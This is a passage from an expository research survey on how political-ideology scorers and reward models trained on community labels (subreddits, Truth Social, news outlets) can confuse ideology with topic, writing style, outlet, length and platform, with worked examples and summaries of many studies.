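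Closely related communities in the study have different tastes. Members of r/askscience strongly favour supportive replies, while members of its parody, r/shittyaskscience, favour them less. All three political forums penalise very casual comments, but r/libertarian rewards formality more than r/republican and r/democrats do. If a developer trained a scorer on votes and used r/libertarian as the right-wing source, the scorer could treat formal prose as right-wing.

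Tastes also change over time. Around the 2020 US presidential election, users of r/republican and r/democrats began to reward humour and supportiveness more, then rewarded them less and less until 2023. The election affected r/libertarian much less. Because the two party forums changed in similar ways, these shifts are less of a problem when the forums are compared over the same period. But if the right-wing votes came from 2020 and the left-wing votes from 2022, a change over time could be mistaken for a political difference.

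These findings rest on predicted votes for machine-written comments, and the prediction model put pairs of real comments in the right order 73.9% of the time. More directly, the model's predictions improved significantly when Park and colleagues added the post's title and the time of the comment, so votes depend on more than a comment's words. Outsiders can also vote, and Reddit doesn't publish who cast each vote. Political subreddits often have rules against brigading, in which outsiders arrive in large numbers to vote.

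### Links to news outlets

A researcher can also label users or forums by the news outlets they link to, using ratings from an organisation such as AllSides, which places American outlets on a scale from left to right. The label then depends on the rater's view of the outlet and on the researcher's assumption that people link to outlets they agree with. But many people link to an article because it made them angry, and others because no other outlet covered the story or offered it without a paywall.

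In their work on GPT-2, Liu and colleagues labelled each article by its outlet, which avoids the second assumption but keeps the first. An outlet's rating summarises thousands of articles, including weather reports and football results. Left-wing and right-wing outlets also reprint the same Associated Press stories, so identical text could get opposite labels.

### Truth Social against Reddit

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) provides the clearest example of a label that mixes ideology with something else. To give language models a political lean, it took right-wing text from Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company, and left-wing text from Democratic-leaning subreddits. The political labels therefore match the platforms exactly. A classifier trained on the raw posts could reach excellent accuracy using hashtags, length or mentions of "this sub", without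 learning any politics.

Agiza and colleagues used a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to remove posts that were low in quality or did not fit the intended ideology. The model then wrote an instruction for each remaining post, so that the post could serve as the reply. This produced 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples. To make preference pairs, the model wrote two new answers to an instruction, one that fitted the ideology and one that opposed it. This gave 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left.

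The rewriting removes much of the platform's style. When the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on the original posts, it answered a question about inflation in lower case: "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The version trained on rewritten pairs produced a polished paragraph. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so the preferred and rejected answers no longer differ by platform. The platform can still influence which subjects the instructions cover.

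The differences between the two answers now reflect Llama's own portrayal of each side. In one right-wing pair, the question is how the writer checks that sources are credible. The preferred answer names the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one describes cross-checking several reputable outlets and names *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the BBC. A reward model trained on this pair would learn to associate right-wing text with mentions of Breitbart, and perhaps with a lack of cross-checking. Neither feature is a position on economic or social questions. The filter could narrow the data in a similar way, if Llama discarded posts by conservatives that it didn't rate as conservative enough.

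Agiza and colleagues trained two small models on the data. For the pairs, they used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the models also took the Political Compass test. The plots show the models shifting in the intended directions. But the prompts that GPT-4 scored asked about the Republican Party, Trump, Sanders and the model's own ideology, so a model could get the intended score by expressing loyalty to the expected politicians or party. One model trained on left-wing Reddit posts described itself as a libertarian who believes in the rule of law.

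### The case for community labels

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use community labels. The labels cover hundreds of thousands of people at almost no cost, and people wrote the text for each other rather than in answer to a researcher's questions. Using community labels also avoids relying on annotators' opinions, which matters because Shen and Rosé's crowdworkers judged posts differently depending on their own politics.

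*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses an alternative to community labels. The researchers ignored the subreddit when labelling Reddit posts. Two language models guessed whether each author was liberal, centrist or conservative, and the researchers kept only the posts on which both agreed. This method handles visitors' posts and complaints about broken links better than a forum label can. But the two models may agree because they share a stereotype, and the method discards the ambiguous posts on which a scorer most needs testing.

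The strongest evidence for community labels comes from a comparison with a survey. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) labelled American Twitter users by the politicians they followed. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets from the Democrats and another on 4.76 million from the Republicans. They had each copy complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and measured how positive the completions were on average.

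In a national survey from April 2020, Americans rated 30 people and groups, from Donald Trump to labour unions. The models correctly identified which party's supporters felt warmer towards each one 97.3% of the time, averaged over five runs. All the tweets were older than the survey, so the models could not have copied its results. Labelling users by the politicians they follow also has an advantage over forum labels, because both sides wrote on the same platform and following a politician is separate from writing the text.

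The margin over simpler methods is small, however. Searching the tweets for each name and averaging their tone gave 28 correct answers out of 30. GPT-3, a newer general-purpose model not trained on these tweets, also got 28 when told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. Always answering "Democrats" would have given 21. The test also pools thousands of tweets and completions for each answer, so it shows that community labels capture how the two groups feel on average, but it doesn't show how well they describe any one tweet. Jiang and colleagues asked about people and groups, so a model could get nearly every answer right without having learned what either side thinks about taxes or abortion.

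## Topic: confound or part of ideology?

A forum scorer measures ideology only if it tells the two forums apart by the political views in their posts. It might use topic instead, since partisan communities rarely discuss the same topics in the same proportions.

Suppose that immigration accounts for 40% of posts in a right-wing community and 10% in a left-wing one, while healthcare accounts for 10% and 40%. Miscellaneous subjects make up the other half of each. The communities are equally large, and the scorer's only input is the topic of each post. Its best strategy is to label every immigration post right-wing and every healthcare post left-wing, and to label the rest at random. In each community, this correctly labels the 40% of posts on the more common of the two subjects and, on average, half of the miscellaneous posts (25% of the total), so its accuracy is 65%.

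Every immigration post gets the same log-odds, ln(0.40 / 0.10) = ln 4, or about 1.39, whether it says "Let them all in" or "Close the border". Given one post from each community on the same subject, the scorer can do no better than chance at telling which is which. But its scores can differ widely between subjects. A post calling for open borders scores 2.77 higher than one calling for the end of public health insurance, so the Bradley–Terry rule gives a 94% chance that the open-borders post is more right-wing.

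A real scorer takes the whole text as input, so topic would be only one of several things that affect its score. The effect of topic is an error unless the choice of topic is part of ideology.

### What a choice of subject reveals

The case for treating topic as a confound is that people can discuss the same topic from opposite sides. Someone who posts about immigration every day cares about the issue, but they could be campaigning for refugees or for mass deportation, and we would have to read the posts to find out which.

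Others would reply that caring about a subject is itself political. Voters tend to trust one party more than the other on a given issue, which political scientists call issue ownership, so each party has a reason to talk about the issues it owns. The media also influence which issues people think are important, which is called agenda setting. A newspaper that puts a crime by an immigrant on its front page every morning is doing something political, even if every article is accurate and neutral in tone.

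The topics people leave out can also be informative. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy studied the language of the US Congress from the 1870s onwards. They note that the Democratic platform of 1948 called for raising the minimum wage from 40 to 75 cents an hour, while the Republican platform didn't mention the minimum wage. In the Congress of 2007–2008, typical Republican phrases were about taxes and illegal immigration, and typical Democratic phrases were about the Iraq war and children's health.

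Gentzkow and colleagues also compared how much a speaker's topic and phrasing reveal about their party. They estimated how well an observer with no initial idea of the party could guess it from the speaker's choice among 22 topics, or from their choice of phrase within a topic, such as "tax relief" rather than "tax breaks". Topic revealed much less than phrasing, and the sharp rise in partisan language since the early 1990s came mainly from phrasing. Topic could matter more on Reddit, though, because users can post about whatever they like, while the legislative timetable determines much of what members of Congress debate.

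For authors who choose their own subjects, then, topic is real evidence of ideology, though probably weak evidence in any single text.

### Guessing an author's party

A single post's topic is weak evidence of its author's ideology, but the topics of many posts together can be strong evidence. If authors in the invented communities pick their subjects at their community's rates, and we average the topic-only scores of 20 posts from each author, the right-wing author gets a higher average than the left-wing one more than 99% of the time, even though the scores don't depend on the opinions in the posts.

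Lee and colleagues found something similar with real users. They labelled 2,000 Reddit users by their standing in r/Conservative or r/democrats and collected up to 100 recent comments from each, excluding comments in those two forums. They also used 22,265 arguments from the debating site Debate.org, written by 3,511 people who had stated their party there. The language models GPT-4o and a small version of Llama then predicted each author's party and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

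From a single text, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 65 out of 100 on Debate.org and 62 on Reddit, while random guessing would score 50 on both. It scored much higher when Lee and colleagues combined its guesses about each person and kept only the most confident ones, rising from 61 to 80 on Reddit texts outside politics, for example. Its scores also varied by subject. On Debate.org, it scored 75 on politics, 74 on religion and 70 on science, but lower on sports, music, fashion and films.

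Some words in the texts where GPT-4o was most confident have no obvious connection to government, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian" (an electric-car maker) far more than Republicans did. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally on Debate.org, and GPT-4o was confident about texts with those words too. A scorer that relied only on topic couldn't use those words to tell the parties apart, so GPT-4o was probably also responding to what people said about these subjects.

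Political and general text were not cleanly separated, however. GPT-4o sorted the subreddits by their descriptions and put r/climateskeptics under science and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after filtering out text that looked political, and GPT-4o still scored 72 on Reddit users' remaining general texts. The Reddit filter scored only 67 at recognising political text, so some political text probably remained.

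These results are about the politics of authors. "I finally traded in my truck for a Rivian" is a reason to guess that its author votes Democratic, and a campaign looking for Democrats would be right to use it. But the sentence makes no political claim, so a left-wing score would be wrong as a measure of the text. A chatbot would get the same left-wing score for recommending a Rivian to someone who asked for a quiet truck.

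### When the user picks the subject

We can separate the two parts of a forum scorer's log-odds. If text a is about topic t, and the training data contain equal numbers of posts from each side, then for an ideal classifier

r(a) = log [P(t | right) / P(t | left)] + log [P(a | t, right) / P(a | t, left)]

The topic part, before the plus sign, depends only on how often each community discusses t, and the rest depends on how each community writes when discussing t. In the invented example, the rest is always zero, and the topic part is 1.39 for immigration.

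The topic part of a forum post's score reflects the poster's decision about what to discuss. When a user asks a chatbot whether the country should admit more immigrants, the user has chosen the topic, and the chatbot could avoid the 1.39 that comes from it only by changing the subject. The argument from issue ownership therefore doesn't apply to chatbots. An auditor who asks ten questions about immigration and two about healthcare will get a more right-wing average than one who does the reverse, even from the same chatbot.

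The part of the score that comes from the topic causes less error when we compare two answers to the same question. If both answers stay on the subject, that part is the same for each and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. It causes the most error in comparisons across subjects, such as a finding that a chatbot is "more conservative on immigration than on healthcare".

A chatbot has some freedom over subject matter. If a user asks what the next government should do first, the answer could be about border security or hospitals. Even an answer about immigration could spend two paragraphs on border enforcement or on labour shortages. This emphasis may well be a form of slant, and an auditor could reasonably measure it. But it would be clearer to report it separately from the position the answer takes, because an answer can focus on border enforcement and still argue for letting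 more people in.

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) had language models classify users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations with chatbots. About 3.9% of the conversations involved politics, and users took a position of their own in 11.6% of those. Among the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4% gave an opinion or argued a case. A scorer that inferred ideology from topic would also assign political views to users in most of the political conversations where they took no position.

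Zu tried to prevent this by giving the models a written rule: "Do not infer ideology purely from the topic." Praising or condemning fascism counts as taking a position, but asking what it is does not. If a message takes no position, the models leave its ideology blank.

Human coders checked 3,000 of the messages and agreed with the main model, GPT-4.1-mini, on whether a message was political 84.9% of the time. The model flagged 92.3% of the messages the coders considered political, and the coders agreed with 77.0% of its flags. They agreed with it on the exact topic 61.3% of the time. For ideology, Zu compared GPT-4.1-mini only with a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and their economic scores correlated at 0.71. That doesn't show that either model followed the rule, because the scores could also correlate if both models scored neutral questions about immigration as right-wing.

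Zu's data on the 2024 US presidential election suggest that topic and opinion can change separately. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner, the share of political conversations about elections rose by 9.9 percentage points outside the United States, with no clear rise in users taking positions. Among American users, position-taking rose by 8.5 points even in political conversations about subjects other than elections.

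### Tone towards a topic

If topic alone is a poor guide, a scorer might do better by also considering whether a text is positive or negative about its topic. *Topic-Specific Sentiment Analysis Can Help Identify Political Ideology* (Bhatia and Deepak, 2018) used this combination to predict the party of speakers in the US House of Representatives. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) examined whether an article's tone changes how left-wing or right-wing it seems, and whether tone affects people and language models equally.

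The study used 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 rated each article's tone towards the people and ideas in it, and Chatterjee combined these ratings by topic. The study compared the experts' labels with labels from Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 expert-labelled articles. It used the same tone ratings with each set of labels.

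Chatterjee estimated the effects with double machine learning. One model predicts an article's ideology label from the topics it covers, and another predicts its tone from the same topics. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values leaves residuals, the variation in ideology and tone that topic coverage doesn't explain. The effect is the slope that relates the ideology residuals to the tone residuals. Labels are coded 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right, and the table shows how far the label moves when tone towards a topic becomes one standard deviation more positive.

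| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Immigration | −0.010 | +0.011 | −0.009 | +0.017 |

The effects for immigration are not statistically significant under any set of labels. Only six of the 20 topics had significant effects under all four sets. These are the first four topics in the table plus Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and five of the six are politicians or parties. Tone seems mainly to show which side an article is on. It probably fails for immigration because an article can be positive about immigrants or about the officers who deport them, and both could count as positive about the topic.

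Chatterjee reports that the models without fine-tuning inflate the effects two- to threefold compared with the experts, but this is true only for Trump. For the other five shared topics, the effects are about 10% to 50% larger. Llama's figures also need some caution because Llama rated both tone and ideology, and the same misreadings may affect both ratings even though it made them in separate sessions.

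The word "cause" in the title is justified only if nothing besides topic coverage affects both tone and ideology, which is a strong assumption. The analysis doesn't control for the outlet, and an outlet that favors Trump may also publish right-wing arguments on other topics. Even if the estimates are causal, they are small. A one-standard-deviation change in tone towards Trump moves the experts' label by about 2% of the distance from left to right.

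### Testing for topic

Within-topic accuracy is the most direct check on a forum scorer. To measure it, we take equal numbers of immigration posts from each forum, see how well the scorer separates them, and repeat this for each topic. The numbers must be equal because a topic-only scorer could otherwise look accurate. In the invented example, four out of five immigration posts come from the right-wing community, so the topic-only scorer would be 80% accurate on an ordinary sample by calling every post right-wing, but only 50% accurate on a balanced one.

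Any neutral texts in the test should also be about the same topic. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of opinions about the war in Gaza, checked its method on a second subject using tweets for and against Trump, but used Reddit comments about Israel and Palestine for the class with no clear stance. A classifier could recognise those comments by their subject or platform, and the paper acknowledges that this class does not test neutrality within a topic.

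High within-topic accuracy rules out a scorer that relies only on broad topics, but the scorer may still rely on subtopics. Gentzkow and colleagues found that in the 2015–2016 Congress, Republicans who discussed health favoured the phrase "mental health", while Democrats talked more about health insurance and Planned Parenthood. A scorer could separate the parties' health speeches by these subjects without detecting any arguments. The same limit applies to models that build topics into the scale, such as the one in Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün's *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (2022). Forum labels add another problem because users of the two forums may write differently whatever the topic, as Shen and Rosé's topic-matched pairs suggested.

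Matched pairs give tighter control. A researcher writes two statements that take opposite positions on one topic but have similar length, tone and vocabulary, then checks whether the scorer rates the right-wing one higher. The topic-only scorer fails every pair because it gives both statements the same score. The pairs that Fulay and colleagues used to study general preference models could be a starting point.

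Passing this test shows that position affects the score, but topic may still affect it more. The next table gives invented scores from a scorer that uses only topic, one that uses only position, and one that adds the two.

| Statement | Topic only | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country should admit more immigrants. | +1.39 | −0.50 | +0.89 |
| The country should admit fewer immigrants. | +1.39 | +0.50 | +1.89 |
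| The government should provide health insurance. | −1.39 | −0.50 | −1.89 |
| Private companies should provide health insurance. | −1.39 | +0.50 | −0.89 |

The combined scorer passes the test because it puts both pairs in the right order, but it also places the call for more immigrants well to the right of the call for private health insurance. Reversing a statement's position moves its score by 1.00, while changing the topic moves it by almost 2.8. Researchers should therefore report both differences, and they shouldn't use a scorer to compare answers on different topics if changing the topic moves its scores more than reversing the position does.

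The results of a matched-pair test also depend on how its writers word the statements. If the right-wing statements say "illegal aliens" and the left-wing ones say "undocumented people", a scorer can pass using vocabulary alone. Short, explicit statements are also easier to classify as left or right than a four-paragraph answer that weighs several considerations.

A third check is to remove a whole topic, such as gun control, from the training data and test the scorer on that topic, so that it cannot rely on having memorised which community talks more about guns. *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (Chen, Walker and Saligrama, 2023) presents a model designed for this kind of transfer. It represents a text as the sum of a neutral context, which carries the theme, and a position, and it predicts ideology from the position alone. Chen and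 colleagues report that what the model learned from some themes in congressional speeches transferred to themes it had not seen. But they labelled those speeches by the speaker's party, so the model may have learned to recognise Republicans by something other than their views.

Failure on a held-out topic is also hard to interpret. As Converse argued, people mostly learn from others which beliefs go together, so a scorer that handles arguments about taxes perfectly may have no way to infer which side favours gun control. Results also vary with the held-out topic. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect stances in Arabic tweets, where the training data included tweets about women's empowerment. The systems did worse on the related topic of women driving than on electric cars and a three-term school year, which were both entirely new to them.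 Albalawi and colleagues suggest that differences in polarisation, dialect and sarcasm could explain this. A developer who held out only electric cars would have overestimated how well the systems handle other topics.

A scorer can also do well on a new topic without measuring ideology. The scorer that only counted exclamation marks, for example, would probably do as well on gun posts as on any others.

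## Style, source and platform culture

A scorer that passes every topic test can still separate r/Conservative from r/democrats by writing style, because each forum has its own slang, typical post length and level of formality. A scorer that relies on style fails the third premise, that it tells the forums apart by the ideology in their posts. The fourth premise, that a score means the same thing outside the forums, is then hard to defend, because a chatbot either lacks the forums' writing habits or has them for unrelated reasons.

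### Recognising the outlet

News articles allow a cleaner test than forum posts, because many outlets share each political label. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. AllSides had rated each article left, centre or right, and only 3.1% of these ratings differed from the rating of the outlet. Baly and colleagues removed author and outlet names from the text, then tested classifiers on 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets.

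Each classifier was trained on two different splits of the data. The usual random split left other articles from the 12 test outlets in the training data, while the stricter split removed them all. The LSTM in the table is an older type of neural network. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 41.7% of the time.

| Training data | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the test outlets | 66.2% | 79.8% |
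| Excludes the test outlets | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Excludes them, with adversarial training | 40.6% | 46.2% |
| Excludes them, with triplet training | 46.4% | 51.4% |

BERT's accuracy at classifying political ideology fell by more than half on articles from outlets that were not in its training data. Baly and colleagues suspected that it had learned to recognise outlets, so they trained it to predict which outlet had published each article. It identified the correct outlet out of 73 for 80.1% of articles, although the most common outlet supplied only 10.2% of them. A model that can identify an article's outlet can then predict the article's ideology from the label that outlet usually has.

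The exact figures for new outlets are uncertain. The most common label's share, 41.7%, is five-twelfths, which suggests that nearly every test article had the same label as its outlet. If so, the test has closer to 12 independent cases than 1,200, and misreading one outlet can lower accuracy by eight points. BERT's 36.8% is therefore not clearly worse than always guessing the most common label, but its 43-point fall is too large for one or two unusual outlets to explain.

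Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to name the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article. The training minimises

L(ideology) − λ L(outlet)

where each L is a classifier's loss and λ, which worked best at 0.7, sets how strongly BERT is pushed to hide the outlet. The method can't remove every trace of the outlet without also removing ideology, because knowing that an article is right-wing already rules out most left-wing outlets.

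Triplet training uses three articles on the same topic. For example, the anchor might be a right-wing article, grouped with a right-wing article from a different outlet and a left-wing article from the anchor's own outlet. Training moves the two right-wing articles closer together and the two articles from the same outlet apart. Every triplet needs two articles from one outlet with different labels, so at least one of them must be among the 1,080 articles whose labels differ from their outlet's rating. Baly and colleagues built 35,017 triplets, all of which rely on those 1,080 articles.

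Even with the better repair, BERT was less accurate than a method that did not use the articles' text. Baly and colleagues predicted each article's label from the Twitter biographies of its outlet's followers and got 62.7% right. Adding the article's text, processed by the triplet-trained model, raised this to 72.0%. Information about the outlet helps to predict the label, but it doesn't show what a particular article argues.

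The developer of a two-forum scorer can't run this test, because holding out r/Conservative would leave only left-wing posts to train on. The same problem affects the scorers of Nakamura and colleagues, which use one subreddit for each ideology, and PoliTune's original posts, which come from one platform for each side. To run the test, a developer would need several forums on each side and would have to report accuracy on forums left out of training.

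### Length, hedging and familiar phrasing

Some habits that identify a source, such as length, are known to affect reward models trained for other purposes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five general preference models. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so it should not change which answer scores higher.

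An older model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred an incorrect answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Hedging also reduced the models' accuracy, which fell by 22.6% on average when Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

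Fein and colleagues studied familiar phrasing by calculating how probable 4,800 answers to real users' questions were under ten language models. An answer that is much more probable under one model than under the others sounds like that model. This resemblance correlated with reward at only about 0.1 on average, ignoring direction, but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Those higher correlations correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked the answers. Some of this variation may reflect quality, since text that sounds like a stronger model may deserve a higher score.

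These models learned from people's preferences between answers, so a forum scorer need not share their biases. It can acquire its own from small differences between the forums. Suppose the median comment has 20 words in r/Conservative and 30 in r/democrats, and the natural logarithm of length is normally distributed in both forums, with a standard deviation of 1. Length alone would identify the forum only 58% of the time. The best possible classifier would still use it, and would add this amount to the log-odds:

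−0.41 × ln(length / 24.5)

For a chatbot answer of 300 words, the length effect would be −1.0, nearly as large as the immigration answer's whole score of 1.2. Cutting the answer to 150 words would move its score 0.28 to the right. A neural network may not extend the pattern in a straight line, but if it does, the forums contain few posts that long to correct it. A feature that barely matters on Reddit can therefore dominate the score of a text from another source.

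Fein and colleagues also tried to remove such biases from trained models. They averaged a model's internal states over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then subtracted it before the model computed its reward. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between reward and length in the older model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

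A forum scorer's developer could use pairs of posts that differ in length but not in argument to find a direction for length, then subtract it. But that direction may also carry useful information. When Fein and colleagues removed the preference for confident answers from five models, two became much worse at favouring confident answers only when they were correct. Subtracting half as much avoided this problem. If right-wing posts in the training data are both shorter and more extreme, removing length could also remove some of the information about ideology.

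### What the base model brings

Some of a scorer's associations come from the large body of text used to pretrain its underlying language model, not from either forum. Training the model as a scorer adjusts what it learned from that text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of a base model's value biases survive preference training. They trained general preference models from two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. They then had each model score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love".

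The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed during roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same, even after 77,000 preference pairs. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of it. When Christian and colleagues tried a third base model, Qwen, its gap with the other two remained even with that many pairs. The base model probably matters more for a developer with only a few thousand labelled posts.

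The base models' word probabilities showed the same contrast before preference training. When asked the same question, the standard chat version of Gemma was also much more likely than Llama's to begin its answer with bold markup.

Christian and colleagues found that, among ten published reward models, those built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and those built on Gemma to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists who study moral values usually associate authority, loyalty and sanctity with conservatives, and care and fairness with liberals, so each family of models favours some values from each side. These results therefore don't show that choosing one base model over the other would make an ideology scorer more right-wing. Christian and colleagues also tested mainly single words, and a base model's preference among words may have little effect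 on how a scorer rates four paragraphs about immigration.

Political classifiers give more direct evidence. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* compares RoBERTa with POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained further on political news. After both were fine-tuned on the same labelled texts, RoBERTa averaged an F1 score of 52.1 on datasets left out of the training and POLITICS averaged 60.8, so the same political labels produced different classifiers. One of the ten datasets comes from the researchers who built POLITICS and could overlap with the news used to train it, which may have raised its score.

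### Measurement invariance

If the same text would get different scores on Reddit and on Twitter, nobody can compare the two platforms by their average scores. Survey researchers have a similar problem, because people answer the same question differently on paper and by telephone. They test for measurement invariance, which requires a score to relate to its construct in the same way in both settings. In the simplest version, each platform has its own equation:

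score = τ + λθ + error

Here θ is the text's ideology. The loading λ is how much the score rises when ideology moves one unit to the right, and the intercept τ is the expected score of a text at the centre. They correspond to a_j and b_j in item response theory, apart from the sign of b_j. Researchers usually test invariance with several indicators of the construct, such as separate scores for arguments about taxes, immigration and abortion. Each level of invariance below also requires the levels above it.

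| Level | What must match across platforms | What researchers can then compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Which indicators belong to which construct | Only whether the construct has the same parts | Tax and abortion scores rise together on Reddit but are unrelated elsewhere |
| Same loadings | How far each indicator rises for one unit of ideology | Gaps between groups within each platform | Blunt posts spread the scores out, and polite posts compress them |
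| Same intercepts | The expected score of a text at a given position | Average scores on different platforms | Casual spelling adds 0.5 to every score on one platform |

Suppose the forum scorer has λ = 1 and τ = 0 on Reddit, but λ = 0.4 and τ = −0.3 on a more formal platform. A moderately right-wing text with θ = 1 would score 1.0 on Reddit and 0.1 on the formal platform. Someone who compared the two scores would conclude that the text from the formal platform was almost neutral.

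A word's loading on an ideology scale can change sign. When government and opposition swapped places in Canada, words such as "member" that had identified one party came to identify the other. These failures are hard to detect in a reward model because it returns a single score, which doesn't show whether its components still measure the same thing. To detect them, researchers would need separate scores for different issues, or readers' ratings of texts from the platforms being compared.

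### From politicians to ordinary users, and from Congress to the web

Most studies of transfer test whether a classifier trained on one kind of text still picks the right side on another, which is a simpler question than invariance. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, compared three groups of American Twitter users: 397 politicians, 1,837 people who stated their politics in their profiles, and 262 people who mentioned politics only occasionally. When they trained and tested a classifier within each group, it was 91% accurate for politicians, 84% for the self-declared users and 68% for the occasional ones. When they trained it on one group and tested it on another, accuracy was between 54% and 72%.

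The 68% is weaker than it looks, because 60% of the occasional users were Democrats. Their labels were also less certain, since crowdworkers had judged each person from at most ten tweets, while the politicians' parties were public knowledge. Still, the groups seem to express their politics differently. Politicians and occasional users shared only 9% of the features that best separated the parties, such as particular words and hashtags. People who post regularly in a partisan forum are probably more like the self-declared users, so a scorer trained on their posts may do badly even on other Reddit users.

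In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues tested transfer between less similar sources. They used speeches in the US Congress, articles from the left-wing site Salon and the right-wing site Townhall, and pages from two political wikis, the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia. The table shows the best AUC from up to three methods (0.5 is chance).

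| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| The wikis | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

The figures of 0.92 and 0.85 come from collections with only one source on each side, as with r/Conservative and r/democrats. Given Baly and colleagues' results, the classifiers probably recognised the websites in part. Yan and colleagues found further evidence when they added congressional speeches to the training data for Salon and Townhall. The speeches never improved accuracy on the two sites, and they reduced it once the training data included at least a tenth of the sites' own articles. If left and right differed in the same way in the speeches and on the sites, the extra examples should have helped. Yan and colleagues conclude that telling Salon from Townhall is a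 different task from telling Democrats from Republicans.

Classifiers transferred better on some topics. When Yan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each topic, those trained on text from Congress reached an AUC of 0.82 on Salon and Townhall for the five most predictable topics, which included healthcare, climate change and foreign policy. Abortion was among the five least predictable, even though the parties plainly disagree on it. A clear political difference on a topic therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on one kind of text will work on another.

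Identifying people's party is also much easier than placing them on an ideological scale. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on House members' speeches, and it identified party from press releases with an AUC of 0.99. Many of the same members appeared in both collections, which may have helped. But within each party, members' scores from speeches had almost no relation to their scores from press releases, so at least one set of scores must have measured something other than a stable position within the party.

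These studies used older methods, but newer classifiers have not solved the problem. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* uses ten datasets of news, tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and short statements. The researchers trained models on nine datasets and tested them on the tenth, then repeated this for each dataset. Their best model for unfamiliar text, a large version of DeBERTa, had an average F1 of 75.4 on datasets in its training data and 66.2 on those left out, where scores ranged from 42.3 to 96.2. Some datasets have two labels and others three, so the averages are a better measure of the drop than of the model's overall performance.

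Training on a variety of sources helped. When the researchers trained POLITICS on just one dataset that included centrist texts, its average F1 was 81.1 on that dataset and 46.4 on the others. Results on podcast descriptions again suggest source leakage. Four base models all scored above 99 after training on 2,000 of these descriptions. Each show has one political label, and its episode descriptions probably repeat the host's name or a standard phrase. The researchers warn that their final models may have learned features of particular outlets.

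### Comparing platforms in 2026

Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, set out a protocol for testing whether a classifier's scores are comparable across Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Quora. They study the sentiment of comments about British economic policy rather than ideology. They propose comparing comments about the same 15 events, such as the September 2022 mini-budget, and testing for measurement invariance across platforms. They would also repeat the sentiment tests with a second, independently trained classifier. If both classifiers fail in the same way, the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

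The paper's main numerical result comes from a simulation. In each of 500 runs, every platform had the same underlying sentiment for 60 days but a different way of turning it into negative, neutral and positive labels. A simple average of the labels had the wrong sign on 13.8 of the 60 days. After a correction based on each platform's true measurement function, this fell to 0.8 days. The simple average did just as well when all the platforms measured sentiment in the same way, so the extra errors came from differences in how they measured it.

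The size of the error depends heavily on the settings, which Ikram and Haig did not fit to any real platform. When they made the starting sentiment slightly negative instead of slightly positive, the simple average never had the wrong sign. A real correction would also have to estimate the measurement functions, so it would work less well.

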